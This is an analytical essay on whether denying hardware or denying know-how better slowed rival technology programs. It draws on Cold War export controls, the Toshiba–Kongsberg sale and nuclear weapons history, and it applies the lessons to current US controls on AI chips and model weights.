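# Denying Know-How versus Denying Hardware to Rival Technology Programs: The Historical Evidence and What It Suggests for AI

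## Two ways to slow a rival's technology program

Governments that fear a rival's weapons or industry have long tried to slow the rival down by restricting what it can buy and learn. Hardware denial means withholding machines, components or materials. Know-how denial means withholding knowledge of how to design, make or operate something, through secrecy, export rules or limits on people's movement. Western states used both against the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and supplier states later used both against countries that wanted nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles. Historians and policy analysts still disagree about which slowed rivals more, and some doubt that either slowed them much.

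AI has brought the question back. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions also cover chipmaking machines, notably the most advanced lithography systems made by the Dutch firm ASML, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The newest restriction is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. It requires a license for chips bound for overseas data centers that supply large amounts of processing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The same rule formally loosened controls on know-how by deleting the export listing for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final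 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That listing was part of a 2025 rule that the government had never enforced.

AI developers need more than chips, though, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute (processing power) needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 60,000 chips this year would need 10,000 next year. The estimate is shaky, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on which family of models they used for calibration. Analysts often combine chips and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year.

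If the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling, restricting chips will eventually stop working. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model and nobody can police AI by counting hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a decent reply. It argues that the same advances usually help whoever trains the largest models, so the country with more chips can stay ahead even as older abilities take less computing power to reproduce. This is more useful to a government that wants to keep a lead than to one that wants to keep a particular ability from a rival permanently.

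Companies do much of the guarding of algorithms, which is a form of know-how denial. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

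### What a government can withhold

Hardware denial can target finished goods, meaning working machines or components, or production equipment, meaning the machines and materials needed to make them. A rival that obtains a finished good can use it or take it apart to copy its design, while one that obtains production equipment can keep making goods for as long as the materials last. In AI, chips are finished goods and lithography systems are production equipment.

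Know-how can also be divided into explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and share as documents, drawings or code, like the paper pattern for the jacket. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment gained by practice, and people learn it mainly by working with those who have it. For example, an apprentice learns how much to ease a sleeve into an armhole by sitting next to someone who does it well.

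Much of the later argument about whether controls "worked" depends on whether the speaker means denying hardware or denying know-how. The best-known breach of Cold War export controls seems to have involved both. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, violating the rules of CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc. Soviet submarines became quieter, and *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study comparing CoCom with today's controls on China, traces the improvement to propellers made with that machinery. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* recounts that the suppliers also updated and fine-tuned software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984, which looks more like a transfer of skill.

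Two other cases are ambiguous in the same way. Soviet engineers copying IBM mainframes had the designs but not the industry to build them, and A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, spread centrifuge technology despite both secrecy and export controls. AI model weights are even more ambiguous, since anyone with access can copy them like a drawing and run them like a finished machine.

The distinctions also determine what goes on a control list. In the 1970s American officials came to think they had been guarding the wrong thing. The Bucy Report of 1976, on which the Defense Department based a new list of critical technologies, stated that "Technology is not science and it is not products." It defined technology as the specific know-how required to design and manufacture a product. Officials so moved their attention from items such as computers and heavy trucks toward design and manufacturing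 knowledge. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that this had the unwelcome result of spreading the controls over much more of the economy, because officials can often tell a military buyer of a product from a civilian one, but manufacturing knowledge is useful to both.

### Regimes and instruments

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) ran from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Their representatives met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies. Many of these, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery, were "dual-use", meaning they had both civilian and military applications. No treaty backed the lists. Galeev and Sastry note that only the United States, out of 17 member states, controlled re-exports, the resale of goods by the first buyer to someone in another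 country.

Two overlapping groups of supplier states coordinate controls on nuclear exports. The Zangger Committee began work in 1971, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of talks among seven suppliers after India's 1974 nuclear test. Each keeps a "trigger list", so called because exporting a listed item triggers a demand for international inspection in the receiving country. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a separate list of dual-use goods. The group's guidelines cover related technology as well as equipment.

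The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary agreement among supplier states that the G7 countries negotiated in secret and announced in April 1987. It had 35 members by 2021. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) describes it as having no provision for verification or enforcement. Each member applies the common guidelines through its own export law. The guidelines call for the greatest restraint on Category I items, which are complete rockets and drones above a set range and payload, their major subsystems, and the facilities for producing them. They set a strong presumption that members will refuse to export a missile. They are stricter about missile factories, whose transfer members will not authorize at all until further notice. Members have more latitude over Category II, which covers lesser systems and a long list of dual-use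 equipment and materials.

The missile list also covers know-how. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) distinguishes "technical data", such as blueprints and manuals, from "technical assistance", such as training and working knowledge, a division that matches the one between explicit and tacit knowledge. Its definition of technology excludes basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. That exemption would matter a great deal for AI, where researchers have published many of the methods a rival would want.

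These regimes work mostly through paperwork. A control list names the goods and technologies that need a license to leave a country, often by a performance threshold. Officials look at the item, the buyer and the declared use, then approve the license, refuse it or attach conditions. Problems tend to arise after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the chip rules depend on being able to check who is using a chip and to catch diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Even so, inspectors can find chips and customs officers can stop them. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives this as a large part of why regulators chose to control compute, since it suited the enforcement systems they already had.

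Governments use other tools to restrict information. They can classify it, which means limiting who may see it and punishing disclosure. They can also limit visits and employment by people who have the knowledge, for example by refusing a visa to a visiting engineer or forbidding a specialist to work for a rival's firm. In a current case, *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that American officials have negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict employees of Tokyo Electron and ASML from maintaining their companies' machines at Chinese facilities. Finally, rules on intangible transfers cover knowledge that crosses a border in an email, a download, a phone call or a training course. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

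### How to measure a delay

The usual yardstick for all of this is delay, the extra time that a rival needs because of a control:

delay = actual time − time the program would have taken without the control

Historians can usually find the first number, or something close to it. They have to estimate the second, because nobody reran the program without the control.

A country's lead over a rival can have many causes, so it doesn't show how long controls delayed the rival. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on the Soviet electronics sector contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He did not estimate how much of that lead the controls caused. Suppose one country builds a missile in six years and its rival takes twelve. If the rival would have needed ten years without the control, the control accounts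 for only two of the six years between them. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded only that the CoCom embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, and the evidence seems to support little more than that.

Leaks are one reason for the caution. Not long after Mountain made his estimate, the CIA disclosed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. A short delay in a case like that reflects weak enforcement and doesn't show how much a tight embargo on the same goods would have hurt.

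Poor management in the rival country causes the opposite error, making a control look stronger than it was. Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet archives in which a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer, often bidding against each other. *Hard Then, Harder Now* considers Soviet economic inefficiency perhaps the most important reason for the technology gap. A recipient's ability to understand, adapt and use the technology it obtains is called absorptive capacity. A country with little of it will be slow with or without an embargo, and so will a country whose leaders never much wanted the weapon, so attributing all the lost years to export controls overstates their effect.

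Governments also rarely apply one control at a time. CoCom kept machines from the Soviet Union during the same decades in which Soviet engineers had very little contact with their American counterparts, so the country was short of both hardware and tacit knowledge. Alberque and Wright credit the MTCR with a part in slowing or stopping several missile programs, but say that diplomatic and economic pressures and incentives also helped. Even if the total delay in such a case is fairly certain, there may be no good way to divide it among its causes.

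Programs that never started are harder to account for because they leave so little evidence. Case studies begin with programs that existed, so a government that considered building a missile, saw what it would cost to get around the controls and dropped the idea will not appear in any table of delays, even though the control worked completely in its case. Alberque and Wright judge that a state that decides to acquire advanced missiles and is willing to pay will likely succeed, but nobody knows how many states were unwilling to pay. Leaving those states out makes both kinds of control look less effective than they were, by an unknown amount, though some of them would have lost interest anyway.

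### When a program needs both

Even with perfect records, there may be no single answer to which control mattered more. A hypothetical country needs one machine-tool slot and one trained crew to build each turbine. Without foreign controls, it would have 100 slots and 100 crews a year, so it would build 100 turbines. A foreign supplier then embargoes machine tools, which cuts the slots to 40. Output falls to 40 turbines, and 60 crews are idle. Next the supplier forbids its engineers to train crews. The number of crews drops to 70, but output stays at 40 because there are still only 40 slots.

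The share of the damage attributed to each control depends on which came first, even though output falls to 40 turbines either way. When the embargo comes first, it appears to have done all the damage and the training ban none. When the training ban comes first, it cuts output from 100 turbines to 70, and the embargo then cuts it from 70 to 40, so each control accounts for a loss of 30.

If the two controls are equally tight, the country has 40 slots and 40 crews. Lifting either the embargo or the training ban alone would not raise output, because the other control would still limit the country to 40 turbines a year. Testing the controls one at a time would suggest that neither has any effect, even though together they reduce output by 60 turbines a year.

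In every case, the scarcer input sets the pace. Where machines are the limit, restricting know-how further has no effect until know-how becomes scarcer than machines. The limiting input can change in the middle of a program. If the turbine builders with 70 crews smuggle in enough machine tools for 90 slots, the crews become the limit, and the training ban that seemed pointless begins to slow the program.

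Real programs are usually more flexible than this, because more of one input can partly make up for less of the other. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 multiplied by experiment compute to the power 0.45. Halving the compute leaves progress at about 73 percent of its old rate, and halving the labor leaves it at about 68 percent, so a cut to either input slows progress unless the other grows. A developer that lost half its compute could keep its pace with roughly 1.8 times as much research labor, but some of that labor now comes from AI systems, which need chips to run.

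## The case for controlling materials and machines

People who prefer hardware denial usually argue first that it is easier to enforce. A machine can only be in one place, so a customs officer can open its crate and an inspector can visit the factory where it is supposed to be. Materials are also used up, so a rival that steals enough enriched uranium for one bomb has to steal more for a second, whereas it can reuse a stolen drawing for every bomb. Theft of knowledge is also hard to notice because the owner still has the drawing, and by the time a government finds out, it can't get the copies back.

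Machines are also easier to control when few firms can build them. Thousands of people may understand how a machine works while only two or three firms can make it, and a government can monitor that few firms. Flynn (2020) applied this reasoning to AI in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Flynn described chipmaking equipment as "relatively easy to define, monitor, track, and control", and export controls on general-purpose AI software as "unlikely to stop its spread". The Soviet copies of IBM mainframes are an older example of knowledge spreading faster than the ability to build the machines.

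### Fissile material and the Nth Country Experiment

The nuclear version of the argument concerns fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. Producing either takes large, expensive plants. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, writes that "access to fissile materials remains the most significant barrier to nuclear proliferation". On this view, a government with a good bomb design is still far from a bomb if it lacks the material, whereas it will eventually find a design once it has the material.

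After the Second World War, many people believed the bomb depended on a secret that a spy could carry off on a few sheets of paper. In the spring of 1964, managers at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began a nearly direct test of that belief. They gave two young physicists the job of designing a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. They called the project the Nth Country Experiment. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had started to worry about an unspecified "Nth" country that would be next.

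David Dobson and David Pipkorn had recently finished doctorates, Dobson at Berkeley and Pipkorn at the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified computing and technical help, but they could not use classified information. They still needed high-level clearances, because American law treats a weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it. A committee of laboratory staff followed their work and communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. Their goal was a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that would give a small country more weight in its foreign relations.

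The managers expected this to take a year, and it took nearly three. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft report in December 1966, and the design had a "hypothetical test" the following April. The two men then gave classified briefings at government agencies, including the CIA, in the style of a television news program. They didn't learn whether the design would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". By Dobson's account, the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

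The same report allows a rough comparison between designing the weapon and producing its fissile material, and the comparison supports guarding the material. The design took about three person-years. According to an appendix on facilities, producing the fissile material was the major expense. A typical estimate was $60 million for the plant, in 1960s dollars, and about $10 million a year to run it with a staff of several hundred. A country could hide three physicists in a university department much more easily than it could hide the plant.

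Nobody built the weapon, though, so the experiment tested only the design on paper. Dobson and Selden thought an ordinary machine shop could have made the device from their report, but none tried. Frank told his audiences that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider "the transfer of knowledge and understanding" much more difficult. The National Security Archive takes this as a reference to tacit knowledge. A shortage of it would be most likely to show in manufacturing, which the experiment did not include.

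The three physicists weren't typical either. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics doctorates. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not. They also had two decades of published research, and even so they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing. They noted possible security leaks, some at the laboratory itself, but censors have removed the details, so outsiders can't judge how much those leaks helped.

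The result is strong evidence that by 1967 secrecy about basic bomb design could delay a country with good physicists by a few years at most, though it is not evidence that secrecy was useless. The Energy Department still withholds most of the report, including the list of public sources the physicists consulted, and the National Security Archive finds it hard to object to special protection for design information.

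The experiment also couldn't address a gap in the fissile-material argument, which is that the material is scarce partly because producing it takes skill. A country that can't buy it has to learn to produce it, so some of what looks like a hardware barrier is a know-how barrier. Pakistan got past it with the help of parts that A.Q. Khan's network bought abroad, but it also needed people who knew how to use them.

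### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

For production equipment, defenders of hardware controls most readily cite the sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union by Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, traced the Soviet interest to John Walker, an American naval officer whose family spy ring told Moscow that the United States could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Soviet trade officials then looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers.

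In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four milling machines for about $17 million, and Kongsberg agreed to supply the computerized controllers that would run them. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, describes the machines as two stories high and weighing 100 to 120 tons each. They could cut very complex shapes because they moved along nine axes at once, while CoCom's rules permitted only two axes. The exporters told their governments they were shipping a simpler model for civilian use.

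This case shows that officials can miss even a 100-ton machine for years if they don't look for it. Wicken points out that customs services in Norway, Japan and the United States weren't equipped to examine shipments, so in practice the controls amounted to checking exporters' paperwork. Norwegian police later found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. By one account, the propeller deal came to light only because a former employee of the trading company that arranged it wrote to CoCom in December 1985.

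Claims about the damage were large and varied widely. *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* (The Christian Science Monitor, July 1987) quoted a Pentagon source who said a secret assessment put the Soviet gain in propeller development at seven to ten years. The United States would supposedly have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next 15 to 20 years to compensate. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) reports that allegations of the cost to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range so wide that it is hard to take either end seriously.

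The dates cast doubt on all of these estimates. Hideo Aoki, a Japanese defense critic, pointed out that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before any of the machines arrived. An interpreter who accompanied the Toshiba technicians said the machines weren't installed and fully tested until the fall of 1984. By then the Soviets had launched the first Akula-class submarine, one of the quiet new submarines that had alarmed the Pentagon. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar told The Christian Science Monitor that it was "highly unlikely" the machines had affected the latest submarines, though he expected them to cause plenty of trouble in the long run.

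The four machines may not even have made submarine propellers. At least two went to a Leningrad shipyard that built only surface ships. Wrubel notes that American officials came to believe the Soviets were using the nine-axis machines for aircraft carriers and a later batch of four smaller Toshiba machines for submarines. According to King's College London, the smaller machines were all running by late 1984. That is also too late to explain the first Akula.

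In a further defense of Toshiba, a law firm it had hired reported that Toshiba technicians had seen similar French machines on a visit to the Soviet Union in 1983. An American government source replied in *Toshiba*, a September 1987 Los Angeles Times news report, that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". That claim is hard to reconcile with the dates above. Toshiba's report also needs some caution, because the company was fighting to keep $2.3 billion of American business at the time.

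Submarines also became quieter for many other reasons. Polmar listed mountings that muffled the engines, quieter pumps, and less noise from water flowing past the hull. Researchers at Norway's defense research establishment believed that many small changes of this kind had been halving the noise roughly every three years. Some American officials blamed Walker for much of the quieting.

Officials in Washington also had reasons to make the sale sound as harmful as possible. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's internal journal, an analyst who worked on the affair recalled that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for sharp increases in submarine funding. Wicken describes a Pentagon office that publicized the case while fighting in Congress to keep export controls strict.

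Wicken also gives what seems the most plausible account of what the Soviets gained. Norwegian experts, and probably American ones, thought that Soviet industry could already make quiet propellers by having craftsmen finish the castings by hand, as the United States still did for much of its own work. Hand finishing was slow, and the Soviets had about 300 submarines. The machines would have let them replace noisy propellers much faster. On this account, the production equipment gave the Soviets a real military advantage by increasing their output, not by teaching them how to make submarines quiet.

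Even this smaller gain didn't come from machines alone. The suppliers did more than the on-site software tuning that Galeev and Sastry describe. Wrubel reports that Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips over 18 months to install the four machines, and that Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them and consult Toshiba's specialists. Along with the controllers, Kongsberg sold software for designing and producing propellers. Its staff trained the users and helped get the systems running, and Bown (2023) credits the company with calibrating the Japanese tools. The Soviets evidently valued the lessons. The interpreter remembered Soviet technicians watching the installers all day, repeating the work at a nearby site at night and coming back exhausted the next morning.

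By the time the affair came out, the machines were already in Leningrad, where no Western government could seize them. Much of what Norway and Japan could still withhold was help in using them. Norway's government stopped Kongsberg's support for the equipment it had delivered, and Japan's barred Toshiba Machine for a year from sending spare parts or servicing machines in the Soviet bloc.

### Chipmaking equipment and AI

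Flynn wrote the CSET brief in February 2020, more than two years before the United States restricted AI chips for China, and ranked the possible targets by how well controls on them would work, with chipmaking equipment first. Firms in the United States had 47 percent of the world market, Japanese firms had 30 percent and Dutch firms 17 percent, so a few friendly governments could close off most of the supply. A single firm made the photolithography machines Flynn used as the main example. It produced a few dozen a year at about $116 million each and still couldn't keep up with orders. A machine that rare is hard to steal or smuggle. The backlog probably also meant that the seller would lose less money by refusing a buyer, since another customer was waiting.

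Flynn ranked AI chips lower because he thought broad controls on them would backfire unless controls on the equipment used to make them came first. Otherwise, China would respond by building up its own chip industry. Software for a specific purpose, trained algorithms and militarily sensitive data were reasonable targets, but existing rules already covered them. General-purpose software, untrained algorithms and most datasets ranked last. Companies had published most of that software and wanted it widely used. Restricting it would also have made the United States less attractive to foreign researchers, many of whom were among the best in the field.

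Parts of this ranking are out of date. The brief describes AI systems trained on hand-labeled data to do one narrow task each. By 2026 the leading systems are general-purpose models, and their developers guard the training methods closely, as Anthropic's redactions in the METR assessment suggest. The argument that companies want their software to spread still applies to published research and open tools, but not to the methods rivals most want, so denying know-how looks more feasible now than it did in 2020.

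The preference for controlling hardware has survived all the same. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argued in 2025 that more chips usually keep a country ahead. The United States government is the most important supporter of this approach in 2026, and its latest rule tightened the controls on chips while dropping the listing for model weights. American policy has not followed Flynn's order exactly, since it restricts chips as well as the machines that make them.

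Flynn put equipment first, reasoning that a control on goods works only until the rival can make them. The brief's example is the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. American export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, so the builders used a Chinese design. Less than a year and a half later, it was the fastest supercomputer in the world, and it remained so for two years. Flynn estimated that the controls gave the Chinese processor industry considerable technical experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned.

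The Chinese factory may have made those processors on imported equipment that an American licensing program had allowed. If so, tighter controls on equipment might have prevented the substitution, which is Flynn's point. But China can also try to replace the imported equipment with its own. Flynn observed that the limits in force in 2020 hadn't led to much substitution, probably because the machines were difficult and expensive to make. Those limits were mild, however. Exporters could usually get licenses for equipment a generation or two behind the best, so Chinese firms had less reason to develop their own than they have had since 2022.

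According to Flynn, the equipment is so hard to copy because it draws on decades of production experience and billions of dollars of research. Most of that is know-how, so a control on chipmaking machines will last about as long as the rival lacks people who could design and build them. A government that relies on such a control has good reason to worry about where those people work.

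## The case for controlling know-how

### The Bucy report

The Bucy report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), reached almost the opposite ranking from Flynn's. The Pentagon advisory panel, led by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, wanted the government to stop controlling most finished goods. Bucy's covering memorandum called control of design and manufacturing know-how "absolutely vital" to the American lead and treated everything else as secondary.

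The panel had four subcommittees, for airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. They found that the critical know-how for jet engines was in design and development, while for chips it was mainly in manufacturing. All four agreed that the detail of how to do things mattered most. Firms had learned that detail slowly and were unlikely to give it away by accident, but they could teach it.

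The subcommittees also ranked 17 ways of passing technology to another country, and the order followed how actively the seller helped the buyer. Turnkey factories, which a foreign firm builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licenses with extensive teaching, joint ventures, technical exchanges with continuing contact, and training. Production equipment sold with know-how ranked sixth, while the same equipment sold without it ranked eleventh. Engineering documents ranked seventh. Sales of products without operating or maintenance data ranked fourteenth, just above undocumented proposals, sales literature and trade exhibits. According to the panel, an effective transfer usually took several years, during which the buyer asked for specific information, tried it out and came back with more questions.

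The subcommittees said that taking a finished product apart rarely revealed how its makers currently designed and manufactured it. The panel therefore wanted officials to judge a product by what it would enable the buyer to do, and to stop relying on the buyer's promises about how it would be used. The panel's own discussion shows that computers fit this rule badly. A large computer installation trained Soviet programmers and gave managers experience in running complex systems, so using the product passed on some know-how.

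The panel also wanted to control some machines. After detailed design and manufacturing instructions, its next priority was "keystone" equipment, the specialized machine that completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose equipment. Computer-controlled machines were often keystones, and the milling machines that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg agreed to sell five years later fit the description well. The panel thought such equipment might be a country's only way to quickly make more of a product it already knew how to make. Wicken thought the Soviets gained something close to this from the sale.

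The panel put know-how first partly because nobody can take it back, and a country that has learned to make one thing can build on the skill to make others. Even so, the panel expected most leads to shrink. Where two countries were improving the same technology in small steps, the one behind would gradually catch up even if controls were in place. Controls would do the most good after a sudden advance, because at first only a few people would understand it and their employers would know it was valuable.

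The panel relied on expert judgment. It admitted that its ranking was arbitrary, and it didn't measure how much time any transfer had saved the Soviet Union. Company executives led all four subcommittees, and their industries stood to gain from looser controls on products. But tighter controls on licenses and turnkey factories would have cost some firms a lot of money, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the advice.

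Congress adopted much of the panel's thinking in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The act told the Defense Department to give priority in its list of critical technologies to three kinds of export, described in almost the panel's words: design and manufacturing know-how, keystone equipment, and goods that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance know-how. But Congress didn't adopt the panel's proposal to free most products from control. Officials still had to control goods, and now had a list of technologies to manage as well. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1979 report by Congress's auditors, had already found the process for deciding what to control unwieldy and time-consuming.

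### Copying the bomb

The Bucy panel offered little historical evidence that documents and products are poor substitutes for teaching. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi found some in the history of nuclear weapons, which they presented in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). They argued that weapons design depended so heavily on tacit knowledge that a long enough break in the work could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, and later designers would have to rediscover much of that knowledge.

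MacKenzie and Spinardi drew part of their evidence from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said that a newcomer with a suitable physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One had tried to put the necessary knowledge into a classified textbook and had given up. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to say that computer models couldn't replace experience. But MacKenzie and Spinardi report that neither the laboratory staff who favored a ban nor the computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge.

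The other evidence is how long each country took. MacKenzie and Spinardi give these dates for the first five nuclear powers:

| Program | Work began | First test | Years | Close contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
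| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet bomb program is the best test of how much documents can help. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet designers had their own ideas but decided that copying the American design would be safer. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, had to justify his request for 70 people, and he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The scientists had particular trouble with manufacturing, and in 1948 the program brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy.

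The documents did help, as did an official history that the American government published in 1945. Together they gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. It's hard to say how much of the remaining four years came from a lack of skill, because the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce fissile material, and even the most experienced designers would have had to wait for it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the historical record mixes these two causes of delay. The Soviet case therefore supports guarding materials about as well as it supports guarding know-how.

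Over twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and when an American law of 1946 ended the collaboration, some of them wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could duplicate the American bomb. Fuchs, who was still spying for the Soviet Union, was especially helpful because he remembered so much. The mission's members knew what the finished bomb should be like, but each had seen only part of the work, and they often didn't know how to make the components. A 1944 plan for a British atomic research establishment assumed fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but by early 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The team also changed the design because of safety worries, so Britain never produced an exact copy.

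The Soviet case is a problem for the tacit-knowledge argument. The Soviet program took four years without anyone who had direct experience of the American project, compared with five years for the British program, which had such people. Stalin gave his program enormous priority, whereas officials in other parts of the British government resisted releasing skilled staff. Money and urgency probably made up for much of the experience the Soviet program lacked.

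China had some contact with foreign experts but learned less from it than it had hoped. The Soviet Union promised in 1957 to supply a prototype bomb, then broke the promise. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers sent to help them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The visitors protected their skill more successfully than their documents. When the Soviet experts left in 1960, the two weapons designers among them left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use.

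The American laboratory at Livermore, founded in 1952 as a competitor to Los Alamos, was the only program in the study that didn't have to produce its own fissile material. It could draw on the national stock, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. But its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed badly. The first didn't destroy the tower that held the device. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, a year later, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955.

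Livermore deliberately chose a different design and unfamiliar materials instead of trying to repeat what Los Alamos had done, so this isn't close to a controlled experiment. Livermore's failures may mostly show that new designs are risky. The foreign programs were generally more cautious, and all seem to have succeeded on their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their view. A shortage of tacit knowledge may have delayed those countries and raised their costs, but it didn't stop them from building a working bomb.

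Pakistan may be a better case. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. One official said that getting a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, cites news reports that China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If those reports are right, Pakistan had both the design and the material for its first weapons, and a lack of skill is the most obvious remaining explanation for any delay.

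Dennis judges that China's gift had minimal effect on the speed of Pakistan's program, because Pakistani scientists still had to learn how to build the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an account in which the scientists needed several years to master the design. But the evidence comes largely from officials and journalists describing a secret program, and nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without China's help.

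Dennis concludes from these cases that a program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but could still succeed. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and thinks the extra time is useful mainly because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure a chance to work. This conclusion seems about right for atomic bombs.

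This argument fits hydrogen bombs less well. Of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, three made the step faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees were also more confident that written knowledge and calculation were enough for this part of the work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that British scientists learned the key to the design by analyzing debris from a 1955 Soviet test that the United States had given them. Scientists who already had atomic bombs apparently lacked mainly an idea, and a clue to it could help them a great deal.

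### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

The nuclear cases are old, and a rival can now steal far more documents than Fuchs could carry. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that copying has still become harder, because weapons have become much more complex. The paper compares Germany before the First World War with China a century later. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had made earlier battleships obsolete, whereas China was struggling to build jet fighters to match America's, despite globalization and cyber espionage.

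Modern weapons are hard to copy because they are complex, with many parts that must work together almost perfectly. In War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, Andrea and Mauro Gilli wrote that a tiny flaw in a stealth aircraft can make it vulnerable to an enemy's countermeasures. Developers find such flaws through years of testing. A thief who gets the final drawings may not learn which mistakes the original engineers made, or how to recognize a new one when the copy behaves differently.

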